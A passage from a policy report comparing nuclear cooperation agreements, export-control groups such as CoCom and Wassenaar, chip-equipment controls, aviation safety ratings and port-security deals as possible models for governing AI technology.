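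The evidence comes from a single regime, and it is hard to observe how much a government gives up by complying. A large side payment may mean that a country gave up a lot, or only that it bargained well. In the Saudi case, the terms do not show whether American officials conceded on inspection because the kingdom would otherwise have rejected the deal or because they wanted the reactor contracts.

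### Whether civilian deals help countries build weapons

The safeguards described so far are meant to separate civilian from military use, but Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) argued in *Spreading Temptation* that they often fail. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that had received more of this help were more likely to start weapons programmes or acquire weapons, especially when they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

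Fuhrmann argues that civilian nuclear aid lowers the cost of trying to build a bomb. Leaders of a country that already has trained engineers and a working reactor are therefore more likely to try when they face a military crisis. He supports this with short histories of India and South Africa, both of which drew on foreign civilian assistance.

Four critics, including Christoph Bluth and Matthew Kroenig, disputed Fuhrmann's argument in *International Security* in 2010, and he replied. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) traced the danger to a narrower category he called sensitive assistance, meaning bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and enrichment or reprocessing plants. If he is right, a supplier can sell reactors fairly safely as long as it withholds that assistance.

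Nicholas Miller (2017) found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000. A reactor programme increases a country's technical ability, but it also attracts foreign attention and makes the country dependent on suppliers who can impose sanctions.

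These results are partly compatible, because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted energy programmes. Many agreements never led to a power reactor, and a country that only received training would have gained skills without the dependence that Miller describes. The sample is also small. Only a couple of dozen countries have ever started a weapons programme, so recoding a few cases can change the result. And a government that already wants a bomb may sign civilian agreements for that reason, which would produce the same correlation even if the agreements had no effect.

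Fuhrmann's main measure, a running count of agreements, counts strict and loose agreements equally, so it cannot show whether a deal like the UAE's is safer than one like Saudi Arabia's. Kroenig's findings are more directly relevant to that question, and they suggest that enrichment deserves the attention it has received.

### How nuclear cooperation does on the three tests

The nine statutory conditions in these agreements are close to uniform, with India the major exception, but practice beyond them varies. Jane Darby Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counted 26 American agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard. Defenders of the Saudi deal can fairly reply that most partners never renounced enrichment. However, every partner except Argentina and Brazil has an Additional Protocol, and those two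 have a joint inspection system that works with the IAEA.

The United States once had a plausible criterion, regional risk, for setting different terms on enrichment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts that the US agreement with Vietnam, which entered into force in 2014, omitted the gold-standard ban on enrichment, while American negotiators still insisted on the ban in talks with Jordan and Saudi Arabia because they thought the Middle East more dangerous. The 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia abandons that criterion in the region for which officials devised it. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said that the kingdom would get a bomb if Iran did, so a rule based on risk would have given it terms at least as strict as the UAE's.

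Chinese, French, South Korean and Russian companies were approved bidders for Saudi Arabia's first reactors by July 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. These alternatives gave Saudi Arabia more bargaining power than its neighbour had, which explains the difference between the two countries' texts better than proliferation risk does.

Looser terms may also spread to other countries. *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, warns that the UAE could use its clause to drop its own restrictions, and that Iran would refuse any limit that Saudi Arabia does not share. The limits on South Korea have already loosened. Its agreement left decisions on enrichment below 20 percent to a joint commission, and in November 2025 the Trump administration dropped the long-standing American objection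 to using that option.

Verifiability is the strongest part of the regime. Inspectors who work for neither party have a legal right to enter, a quantity to measure and a board of governors to report to. The 1960s transfer also allows a bilateral deal to use this inspection system, as the Saudi agreement does. However, if inspectors have different rights in different countries, a clean report means different things in each, and an outsider would need to know which Saudi sites count as covered to understand what the IAEA checked there. Menton notes that it is also unclear who will pay for the extra inspections.

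The obligations created by these agreements have lasted better than the bargains behind them. Safeguards on exported material have no expiry date, so they continue after the agreement ends. But each side has reopened terms that the other thought settled. In 1978, in response to India's nuclear test, the US Congress imposed most of the present conditions and told the president to renegotiate existing agreements. India refused full inspection, and the United States stopped supplying fuel to the Tarapur power station, which an American company had built. France took over the supply in 1982. Euratom did not accept a new agreement until the mid-1990s, and successive presidents used yearly waivers to keep the trade going until then.

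The Saudi deal faces similar uncertainty before it begins. The day after the final signature, President Trump announced that it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition, and Davenport (2026) reported in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* that the kingdom had not responded. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the deal's opponents plan to seek further restrictions. Congress has restricted such a deal before. It let a 1985 agreement with China take effect but blocked export licences until the president certified China's conduct, which did not happen until 1998.

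### Where the comparison with AI fails

IAEA accounting works because uranium and plutonium are physical. If someone takes 8 kilograms from a store, the store is 8 kilograms lighter. But a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would still balance after a complete theft. The equivalent of the fourth condition would be equally weak, since a government that returned a model's weights could keep a copy.

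The ninth condition has no easy counterpart in AI either. The United States has consent rights over plutonium that a foreign operator makes in an American reactor, and inspectors can trace that plutonium because the fuel rods containing it are radioactive, heavy and few. A model trained on American chips has no such physical features. Its owner can copy it, retrain it or merge it with another model, and after a few steps it may be impossible to prove where it came from.

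Limits on AI capability are also harder to write than limits on uranium enrichment. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4 percent or 20 percent, and the number means the same thing in every country. No instrument measures how dangerous an AI model is. Testers have to choose questions, and a model may do better with different prompts or extra tools, so two competent laboratories can disagree about the same system.

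Chips resemble nuclear equipment more closely than software does. They have serial numbers, stay in buildings and come from a few factories, so inspectors could count them as they count fuel rods. But a data centre sends its valuable product out over a network, which is harder to monitor than the shielded containers, weighing many tonnes, that carry plutonium out of a reactor. An inspector who accounted for every chip would still need customer records to learn who had been using them.

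## Export-control groups and side agreements among suppliers

Since the start of the Cold War, supplier states have agreed on goods that none of them will export without a licence, so that they do not undercut one another's conditions. Most of these agreements are informal, with no treaty and no inspectors, and governments have kept some of them secret.

### CoCom and its veto

In 1949 the United States and its western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and Australia. The members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, the French government had to ask the committee, where any member could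 block the sale.

This veto stopped members from openly winning orders by being less strict than the others, but it worked only on sales that governments knew about. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The export papers described simpler machines that needed no approval. CoCom had no inspectors, and its members learned of the sale only when someone from the Japanese trading firm that handled the deal wrote to the committee. The US Congress imposed trade sanctions on both manufacturers in 1988.

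Members could also abandon a common policy. From 1952, CoCom's controls on China were stricter than those on the Soviet Union. Britain, which wanted to sell more to China, dropped the extra restrictions on its own in 1957, and most other members soon followed. The members closed CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

### What members of the Wassenaar Arrangement promise

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom. According to its own history, 33 states, including Russia, founded it in 1996. It now has 42 members.

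Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement promise to require export licences for everything on two common lists, one of weapons and one of dual-use goods. As Brockmann explains in *The multilateral export control regimes*, they take all decisions by consensus, and these decisions are politically but not legally binding. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that each government alone decides whether to grant a licence. A member can therefore block a change to the lists but not another member's sale.

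Members must report some decisions instead. A government that refuses a licence for a sensitive dual-use item tells the others. If another member approves essentially the same sale within three years, it has to notify the group within 60 days. This is meant to make undercutting embarrassing, but the notices are confidential, so only other governments see them.

Informal groups can agree to refuse certain exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, covers missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and its members have agreed to refuse exports of these systems except on rare occasions. Such an agreement is easier to reach for long-range missiles, which have few civilian buyers, than for the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list, which includes many ordinary commercial goods.

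### One item from proposal to national law

Software for designing the most advanced chips shows how the Wassenaar process works. Chips contain billions of transistors, tiny switches that use a gate to turn current on and off. In the newest type, called "gate-all-around", the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, which reduces leakage and lets engineers make the switch smaller. Engineers need specialised software to lay out a chip with these transistors.

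A member that wants to control such an item proposes a technical definition. Experts from the member governments negotiate the wording in working groups, and the annual plenary, usually in December, adopts whatever all members accept. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that adding a new technology can take up to three years.

The plenary agreed to control the chip-design software in December 2021, but companies had no new obligation until their own governments acted. BIS added the software to the American list in August 2022, as one of four technologies that it handled ahead of the rest. The European Union added it in January 2023. BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) brought in other changes from the same plenary in February 2023, 14 months after the meeting. Some national lists show where an entry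 came from. The UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025), for example, marks entries from Wassenaar with a W.

From then on, a company in London and one in California both needed a licence to export the same software, but British and American officials decided separately whether to grant one for a given customer.

### Russia's veto and the controls that members adopted without it

Two months after that plenary, Russia invaded Ukraine, a fellow member of the Arrangement. Brockmann writes that members exchanged accusations in several export-control groups that year, though the technical experts kept meeting. Russia later vetoed several proposed additions to the Wassenaar lists, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. CoCom never had this problem, because the countries its controls targeted were not members.

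Other members responded by writing the blocked controls into their own law. France did so in February 2024, followed by Britain, Canada, the United States and others. Their controls covered quantum computers, machines for making advanced chips and technology for producing gate-all-around transistors. Governments gave slightly different reasons. CSIS quotes Japan's aim to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement" and Norway's warning that controls work only if many countries adopt them.

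The EU found it harder to act because its common list follows international commitments. In May 2024, EU ministers promised to work on bringing the controls Russia had blocked into EU law (Export Compliance Daily, *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*, 2024). The Commission did this in its 2025 update of the list, which includes items that EU member states had endorsed but the groups could not agree on unanimously (University of Liège summary, 2025).

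Governments had already discussed many of these items in Wassenaar, which helped them write similar definitions afterwards. The group was still useful for drafting controls even when it could not adopt them. But members that did not join the national effort have no duty to follow it, and they include countries with large industries, such as India and Turkey.

American and European officials considered continuing the Wassenaar Arrangement without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one", according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Because the Arrangement decides by consensus, Russia could presumably veto its own expulsion. The Arrangement has kept all its members and still makes small updates. A chair's statement from the December 2025 plenary, on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists new guidance for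 company compliance programmes among the year's results. SIPRI found in 2026 that agreement was slow even without a veto, so Russia is not the only cause of delay.

### The 2023 understanding on chip-making machines

American companies design most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, so the United States could control the chips largely on its own. It could not do the same with chipmaking machines, because the Dutch company ASML leads the market in lithography (printing circuit patterns on silicon with light) and Japanese companies make many of the other tools.

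In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of chip-making equipment to advanced Chinese factories and barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence. American manufacturers complained that foreign competitors could take over the sales. In January 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding with American officials in Washington that the Netherlands and Japan would introduce their own controls.

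The three governments have never published the terms. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in March that her government would control certain machines for national security reasons, without naming China or ASML. Japan's trade minister said Japan's measures did not target any particular country. The public can read the resulting national rules, but not what the governments agreed about refusing licences, servicing machines already in China, or anything the United States offered in return.

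| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022, extended in 2023 | September 2023 | July 2023 |
| Equipment | Specified machines, plus other goods for advanced Chinese chip factories | Certain lithography and deposition machines | 23 types, from cleaning to testing |
| Destinations | China and other listed countries | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with easier licensing for 42 places |
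| Servicing in China | Americans need a licence to support advanced factories | No equivalent general ban | No equivalent general ban |

The Dutch and Japanese rules look more even-handed than the American ones because they do not single out China. But officials can apply them strictly to China and leniently elsewhere, so the published text is weak evidence of consistent treatment.

The rules also left gaps that American officials tried to close on their own. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, even if they contained very little American technology. In September 2024, the Dutch government matched this control with its own licence requirement for those models, so ASML could apply in The Hague instead of Washington and the Netherlands regained the decision over those exports.

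The understanding has lasted despite being informal. The Dutch cabinet fell in July 2023, before the new rule took effect, and a different coalition extended the controls in 2024. The controls also remained in force after the US presidency changed hands in 2025.

### A licence exception for countries that match

In September 2024, BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) imposed a worldwide licence requirement on quantum, chip-making and metal 3D-printing items for which Wassenaar had not adopted controls. It also created License Exception IEC ("Implemented Export Controls"), which lets exporters send an item without a licence to any country whose government has an equivalent control on that item. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) describes this as a framework for controls that allies adopt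 outside the formal groups.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a public table of the countries eligible to receive each item without a licence. If a country controls exports of quantum computers but not the listed 3D printers, for example, an American company can ship it a quantum computer without a licence but needs one for the printer. When that country's government adds the printers to its own control list with equivalent technical limits, BIS can add the country to the table for printers. Every government can meet the same criterion without negotiating a separate treaty.

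The reward for matching a US control depends on the country's relationship with the United States. BIS presumes it will approve license applications for close partners that have not matched a control, so matching mainly saves them paperwork and delay. Many other countries have more to gain, because BIS reviews applications for them case by case. BIS presumes it will refuse applications for China and other countries in its most restricted groups.

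The exception is more consistent than the Saudi and Emirati nuclear agreements, because the criterion is public and BIS applies it item by item. An outsider can also compare a country's control list with the American one. But the test is whether countries have similar laws, so a government could copy the American list, approve every export to China and still appear to qualify, although BIS could remove the country from the table.

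Matching under this exception is voluntary, and a government that declines misses out only on easier access to American goods. A few months later, BIS used a different reward in the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave a group of favoured countries easier access to advanced AI chips.

### The MATCH Act

American lawmakers want to make it much harder for allies to refuse to match American export controls. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, reached the House in April 2026 and won committee approval that month. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor, argued in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that American controls on chip-making equipment were stronger than those of close allies, and that this put American companies at a disadvantage.

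Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), as introduced, the process has several steps:

1. Within 60 days, US agencies identify the important machines that China and other "countries of concern" cannot yet make in volume at comparable quality.
2. American diplomats ask allied suppliers to ban sales of those machines to these countries, along with sales to and servicing at listed factories.
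3. After 150 days, officials either certify that every allied supplier has adopted controls with the same practical effect or name those that have not. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. The United States then applies its own controls to machines exported from the countries it has named.
5. Officials may lift these controls if the country later matches, and must reimpose them if it weakens its rules.

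This bill addresses a gap in the 2024 exception by requiring allies to match the policy of refusing licences as well as the list of controlled goods. It would also require American officials to check whether allies kept to that policy. The criterion is the same for every allied supplier, but the bill would mainly affect a few companies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon as the primary targets.

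China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's annual revenue, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026). Reiners warns that China could retaliate against the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing its machines there, and that forcing Europe to comply could strengthen politicians who oppose the United States. In his view, the bill looked unlikely to pass until reports of smuggled Nvidia chips revived support for tougher controls.

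Congress was trying to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence act before the end-of-year recess, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 5 December 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected that allies should settle export controls by consultation. Congress has punished an allied company over export controls before, but that company, Toshiba Machine, had broken a rule that its own government had accepted. The MATCH Act would apply to companies that had obeyed their national law.

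The durability of the MATCH Act's controls is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes them as nearly permanent because an administration could no longer change them at will. But the bill as introduced would expire after five years, and Reiners expects the White House to keep discretion over how aggressively to apply it.

### The case for informal groups

Because these groups are informal, governments can adopt a new control without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty, and countries with quite different foreign policies can belong to the same group. Brockmann notes that a growing number of non-member states also apply the groups' control lists, which gives exporters similar definitions in many countries and leaves buyers fewer places to look for weaker controls.

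Secrecy can also help. The Dutch and Japanese governments might have found it harder to restrict their companies' exports if they had signed a public agreement against China, an important trading partner. Countries may also refuse to share intelligence about a suspicious buyer unless the others keep it confidential.

Outsiders, however, can check very little of what Wassenaar's members do. They can compare control lists, which are fairly consistent, but not licensing decisions, which account for much of the difference between members. No international inspector checks whether governments enforce their rules or where goods go after delivery. Unlike the buyers who preferred IAEA inspectors to American ones, Wassenaar's members are mostly suppliers, so they have less reason to invite anyone to examine their licensing offices.

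The Wassenaar Arrangement is 30 years old, but one member's veto stopped it from adopting several important controls. The national laws that members based on its lists stay in force even when the group cannot agree, unless a government repeals its own.

Export-control groups decide which goods need a licence, but generally leave the conditions of each sale to the exporting government. Members could agree on a performance threshold for chips, much as they agree on technical limits for machines. That would spread a security requirement, but it would not oblige buyers to test models or report accidents.

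### China's draft controls on AI technology

China, now an important supplier of AI, joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 but is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI reports that China's attempts to join other export-control groups stalled because members had concerns about its record and because its own interest declined.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that the proposed bans include core technologies of large models trained on important sensitive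 national data and of agents that serve defence or core government work.

The draft is a single-government rule that sorts exports by technology. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a model containing restricted technology on a foreign customer's servers, but customers abroad could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. This is almost the reverse of the American rule of November 2026, which targets remote use.

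Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. The controls would not apply to Chinese models that people have already downloaded, though they could affect later ones. The commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable, with simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad.

One stated purpose of the draft is to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. China and the United States therefore share at least one concern. But the draft mainly covers which technology leaves China, and AsiaOne's description of it includes no duty on foreign operators to screen customers or test models. A country that found American conditions too strict could still turn to a Chinese supplier, though perhaps not for its best technology.

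Public consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register certain overseas transfers. This gives Chinese officials a record of the trade before they decide how much of it to restrict, but foreign governments have no right to see that record.

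## Airline safety and port security

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of goods to control, but each member makes its own licensing decisions. Governments have gone further in civil aviation, where nearly every state accepts the same written standards and outside officials check how well each state applies them. Port security allows a more direct comparison of bilateral deals and uniform rules, because after September 2001 the United States made separate deals on security at foreign ports while maritime states were writing a common code.

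### The Chicago Convention and the American ratings

When a foreign airliner lands in New York, American inspectors cannot recheck every pilot's training and every past repair. The Chicago Convention, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month at the end of 1944, therefore makes each state responsible for licensing its own pilots, certifying its own aircraft and supervising its own airlines. Other states recognise these licences and certificates as long as the requirements for them meet common minimum standards.

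The convention's 19 annexes contain the detailed standards, on subjects such as pilot licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, writes and updates them. A state that doesn't follow a standard can notify ICAO of the difference, so the annexes are less binding than most treaty texts.

For decades no outsider systematically checked whether governments met their airline safety obligations. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people, and American officials began to look more closely at the governments that oversee foreign airlines. In August 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up the International Aviation Safety Assessment programme.

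FAA assessors rate a country's regulator, not its airlines, so a careful airline can suffer for having a weak regulator at home. The assessors use ICAO's standards instead of the FAA's own stricter rules, and they look at the eight elements of oversight listed in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. These include the aviation law, the number and training of technical staff, the licensing of airlines, continued surveillance, and whether officials get safety problems fixed.

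A country that meets the standards gets a Category 1 rating, and one that does not gets Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer scrutiny, but cannot add any. American airlines must also stop selling seats under their own flight codes on that country's planes. These restrictions are milder than a ban, so the FAA can impose them without stranding passengers. They hurt the country's airlines more as competitors expand, which gives those airlines a reason to press their government for reform.

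The FAA has published the ratings since 1994 and tightened the programme in a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). The freeze on new services now begins when the FAA notifies a country that it will be reassessed for safety concerns, instead of after a downgrade. One purpose is to protect regulators from outside pressure to delay.

The standard is the same for every country, but the FAA decides which countries to reassess. It runs a risk analysis at least once a year, using ICAO's audit findings, inspections of parked aircraft, complaints and inquiries from Congress. The policy statement lists these factors but not their weights, so outsiders can check why a country got its rating more easily than why the FAA chose to reassess it.

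The programme also covers only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or carry an American airline's code, so it puts no pressure on other governments.

### ICAO's audits

A foreign regulator that can freeze a competitor's airlines may abuse that power or appear to. ICAO's own audits, which began in 1999, partly address this concern because they cover every member state, including the United States. Unlike IAEA inspectors, who count material at particular sites, ICAO's auditors examine a government's system of supervision.

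ICAO's safety audits had covered 187 states by January 2025, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*. ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024* records that states audited in those years had, on average, implemented 68.67 percent of what the auditors check, but only 56.05 percent in accident investigation. Anyone can use ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* to look up a country's scores and compare them with the world average. Few of the arrangements in nuclear trade or export control give outsiders as much information.

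ICAO marks a government that is failing badly at supervision with a "significant safety concern", which appears as a red flag beside the country's name. ICAO cannot ground airlines, so the effect depends on what other governments do with the information. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses aviation as a model for AI and gives several examples. China, for instance, recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner from there crashed in the Sinai desert. Other governments could consider that decision when making their own.

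### Mexico's downgrade, 2021 to 2023

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021. On 25 May 2021 it moved the country to Category 2, citing several failures to meet ICAO's minimum standards (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021)). Aeromexico could not fly its newly delivered planes to the United States, and Volaris had to shelve several new routes, as Madry (2023) reported for Reuters. Foreign airlines kept adding flights. The head of Mexico's air transport chamber put the industry's losses at more than $1 billion, though an industry lobby has an incentive to give a high estimate.

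Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) puts Mexican airlines' share of the Mexico–US market at 32 percent before Mexico's safety rating was downgraded and about 27 percent in the first half of 2023. Mexico Now's *Mexican airlines recover market share against U.S. airlines* puts it at 26.5 percent in May 2021, falling to 21 percent by March 2022 and recovering to 27.3 percent in November 2023. The starting shares differ, and May 2021 was a pandemic month, so neither series isolates the effect of the rating. Both are consistent with a loss of around five percentage points.

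The FAA sent experts to Mexico several times under technical assistance agreements to help it regain the rating. More than a year after the downgrade, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*, the FAA's specialists found the original problems fixed but raised new concerns about legislation, budgets, hiring and technical systems. The Mexican Congress then changed the Civil Aviation Law in a reform published on 3 May 2023.

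After the last audit, in June, three low-level concerns remained, one of them about medical examinations for aviation workers. A week after the audit ended, Mexico's regulator announced that it would temporarily accept expired medical examinations because only a handful of centres could perform them. The FAA restored Mexico's Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after removing it (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023)).

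A foreign agency's finding thus helped change a Mexican statute, but Mexico's airlines depend heavily on American routes. Thailand had much less at stake. The FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating in 2015 after finding 36 deficiencies, including too few qualified inspectors, and did not restore it until April 2025. Thai Airways had ended its loss-making American flights shortly before the downgrade and had no immediate plans to resume them, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1*.

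Thailand responded more quickly to ICAO's red flag, which lasted from 18 June 2015 until 6 October 2017, according to *Thailand red flag lifted* by CAAT, the Thai regulator. Mexico took about as long to satisfy the FAA. Japan and South Korea had restricted new Thai flights in 2015, and Thai airlines earned far more in those markets than in the United States.

A country with a good safety rating can still lose market access over other disputes. The US Department of Transportation later withdrew approval for 13 Mexican airline routes, accusing Mexico of breaking its aviation commitments. Officials openly treated this as a trade measure and left Mexico's safety rating unchanged, so the rating remained a measure of safety.

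### Whether the checks made flying safer

As evidence for its programme, the FAA reports that its first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities it examined, and that by 2022, 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because since 2013 the FAA has stopped rating countries that have no relevant flights and little contact with it, and some of those were in Category 2. The 90 percent figure also measures compliance with oversight standards, not accidents.

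Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times more passengers in 2019. Jet engines, radar, better weather forecasts and simulators all arrived in those 75 years, so the comparison cannot show what ICAO contributed. It is even weaker evidence for the ratings and audits, which began only in the 1990s.

Crashes are too rare for a direct test that compares countries' accident rates before and after a downgrade. Suppose a country's airlines make 100,000 flights a year and have two fatal accidents per million flights. They would average one crash every five years, or about 0.47 during a 28-month downgrade. If reforms halved the risk, the expected number would be 0.23. The chance of no crash during the downgrade would be 63 percent without the reforms and 79 percent with them, so a downgrade without an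 accident would be very weak evidence that the risk had fallen. Combining many downgrades would help, but many of the airlines that have fatal crashes don't publish the flight data needed to calculate a rate.

Economists have had more success measuring the penalty of a downgrade. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in downgraded countries with the change over the same period in others. It then uses a table of the links between Malaysian industries to trace how losses in aviation, which it treats as a key sector, spread to suppliers and customers. The study supports the claim that a downgrade is costly enough to influence a government, but not the claim that it makes passengers safer.

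Airlines audited by their trade association, IATA, tend to have fewer accidents than others. But airlines choose whether to be audited, and well-run ones are more likely to pass, so the difference is only weak evidence that auditing improves safety.

### American inspectors in foreign ports

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists would hide a weapon in one of the millions of shipping containers that enter the country each year. Finding a nuclear device after it had reached an American harbour would be too late, so in January 2002 the US Customs Service announced the Container Security Initiative, which moves inspections to the port of loading. Foreign ports are under their own governments' laws, so the United States had to ask each government for permission.

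The procedure has four steps:

1. The shipping line sends American customs a description of the cargo at least 24 hours before loading.
2. A computer system scores each container for risk.
3. American officers review the high scores and ask the host country's customs service to examine particular containers.
4. Host officers examine them, usually with a large X-ray or gamma-ray machine.

If the host declines, the Americans can tell the shipping line not to load the container or can inspect it on arrival. The offer was reciprocal, and Canada and Japan sent officers to American ports.

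The programme began operating in Rotterdam in September 2002, eight months after it was announced. By late 2007 it had reached 58 ports, which handled more than 80 percent of the container cargo bound for the United States.

The common rule came from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), ICAO's counterpart for shipping. In December 2002 its member states adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code, which took effect on 1 July 2004. This was unusually fast for a treaty, because governments attached the code to an existing treaty on ship safety instead of waiting for each parliament to ratify a new one. Amendments to that treaty take effect on a set date unless enough members object.

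The ISPS Code covers passenger ships, cargo ships of 500 gross tons or more on international voyages, and the ports that serve them. Each ship and port facility must assess its risks, write a security plan, appoint a security officer and be able to move between three alert levels, but the code does not require container scanning. Governments approve the plans of their own ports and issue certificates to ships that fly their flag.

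| | Container Security Initiative | ISPS Code |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Separate deals, port by port | One text for all member states |
| Speed | First port after 8 months, 58 ports after less than 6 years | In force less than 19 months after adoption |
| Coverage | Most container cargo bound for the United States | International ports and larger ships almost everywhere |
| Object of the check | Individual containers | Security plans and procedures |
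| Inspectors | Host customs officers, at American request | Each government, for its own ports and ships |
| Published results | Mostly through audits of the programme for Congress | No public scores like ICAO's |

The IMO audits member governments but doesn't send inspectors into ports. The US Coast Guard has partly filled this gap since 2004 by visiting foreign ports to see how they apply the code. It publishes the names of countries whose ports lack effective security measures, and a ship that has recently called at one of those ports may have to post extra guards, be boarded or stay out of American harbours. Like the FAA, the Coast Guard checks whether other countries meet a multilateral standard and uses access to the American market to enforce it. Its restrictions apply to ships of any flag, so shipowners have a reason to avoid badly protected ports.

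### What auditors found in the port deals

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the container programme repeatedly. Its 2005 report *Container Security* found that staff shortages at some ports had left 35 percent of US-bound shipments from participating ports unscreened before departure. Host officials had not examined 28 percent of the containers that US officials referred to them. They rarely refused outright, and the usual reasons were practical, such as the container already being on board or local information that lowered the risk.

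American customs also could not tell how good the examinations were. GAO had recommended minimum technical requirements for host countries' scanners in 2005, but in *Supply Chain Security* (2008) it reported that American customs still did not systematically collect information on the equipment, staff and procedures that hosts used. An "examined" container could therefore have had a thorough or a poor scan, depending on the port. Verification was stronger than under the ISPS Code because American officers were present at the ports, but it did not cover the host's own work.

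The choice of ports was the weakest point. In a 2013 report, GAO applied American customs' own risk model and found no American presence at about half of the ports rated high-risk. About a fifth of the participating ports were in lower-risk places. Officials had started with the busiest ports and with willing governments. This was a sensible way to cover cargo quickly, but cargo volume is a poor guide to where a terrorist would load a weapon. Closing a low-risk post would also have offended the host government, an example of how a bilateral deal that is easy to sign can be awkward to end, even for a much stronger country.

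In 2007, Congress set a uniform rule requiring every US-bound container to be scanned at the foreign port by July 2012. In pilot projects, three smaller ports scanned more than half of their containers, while two large ones never sustained more than about 5 percent, according to a 2009 GAO report. Successive secretaries of homeland security have postponed the deadline since 2012, so the requirement has never applied in practice.

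### Why the European Commission objected

Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands joined the container programme in the summer of 2002. Early in 2003 the European Commission opened infringement proceedings, its process against member states it believes have broken EU law. It argued that member states had no power to make such customs deals on their own because the EU is a customs union with a common external trade policy. Its case was stronger because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in November 2002 against eight member states over their separate aviation agreements with the United States.

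The Commission also objected on economic grounds. If containers from Rotterdam cleared American customs faster than containers from a port without American officers, shippers would move their business to Rotterdam. Each government therefore had a reason to sign quickly, whatever it thought of foreign officers on its docks, because its neighbours' ports were competing for the same cargo. Guzman described the same pressure among countries competing for investment.

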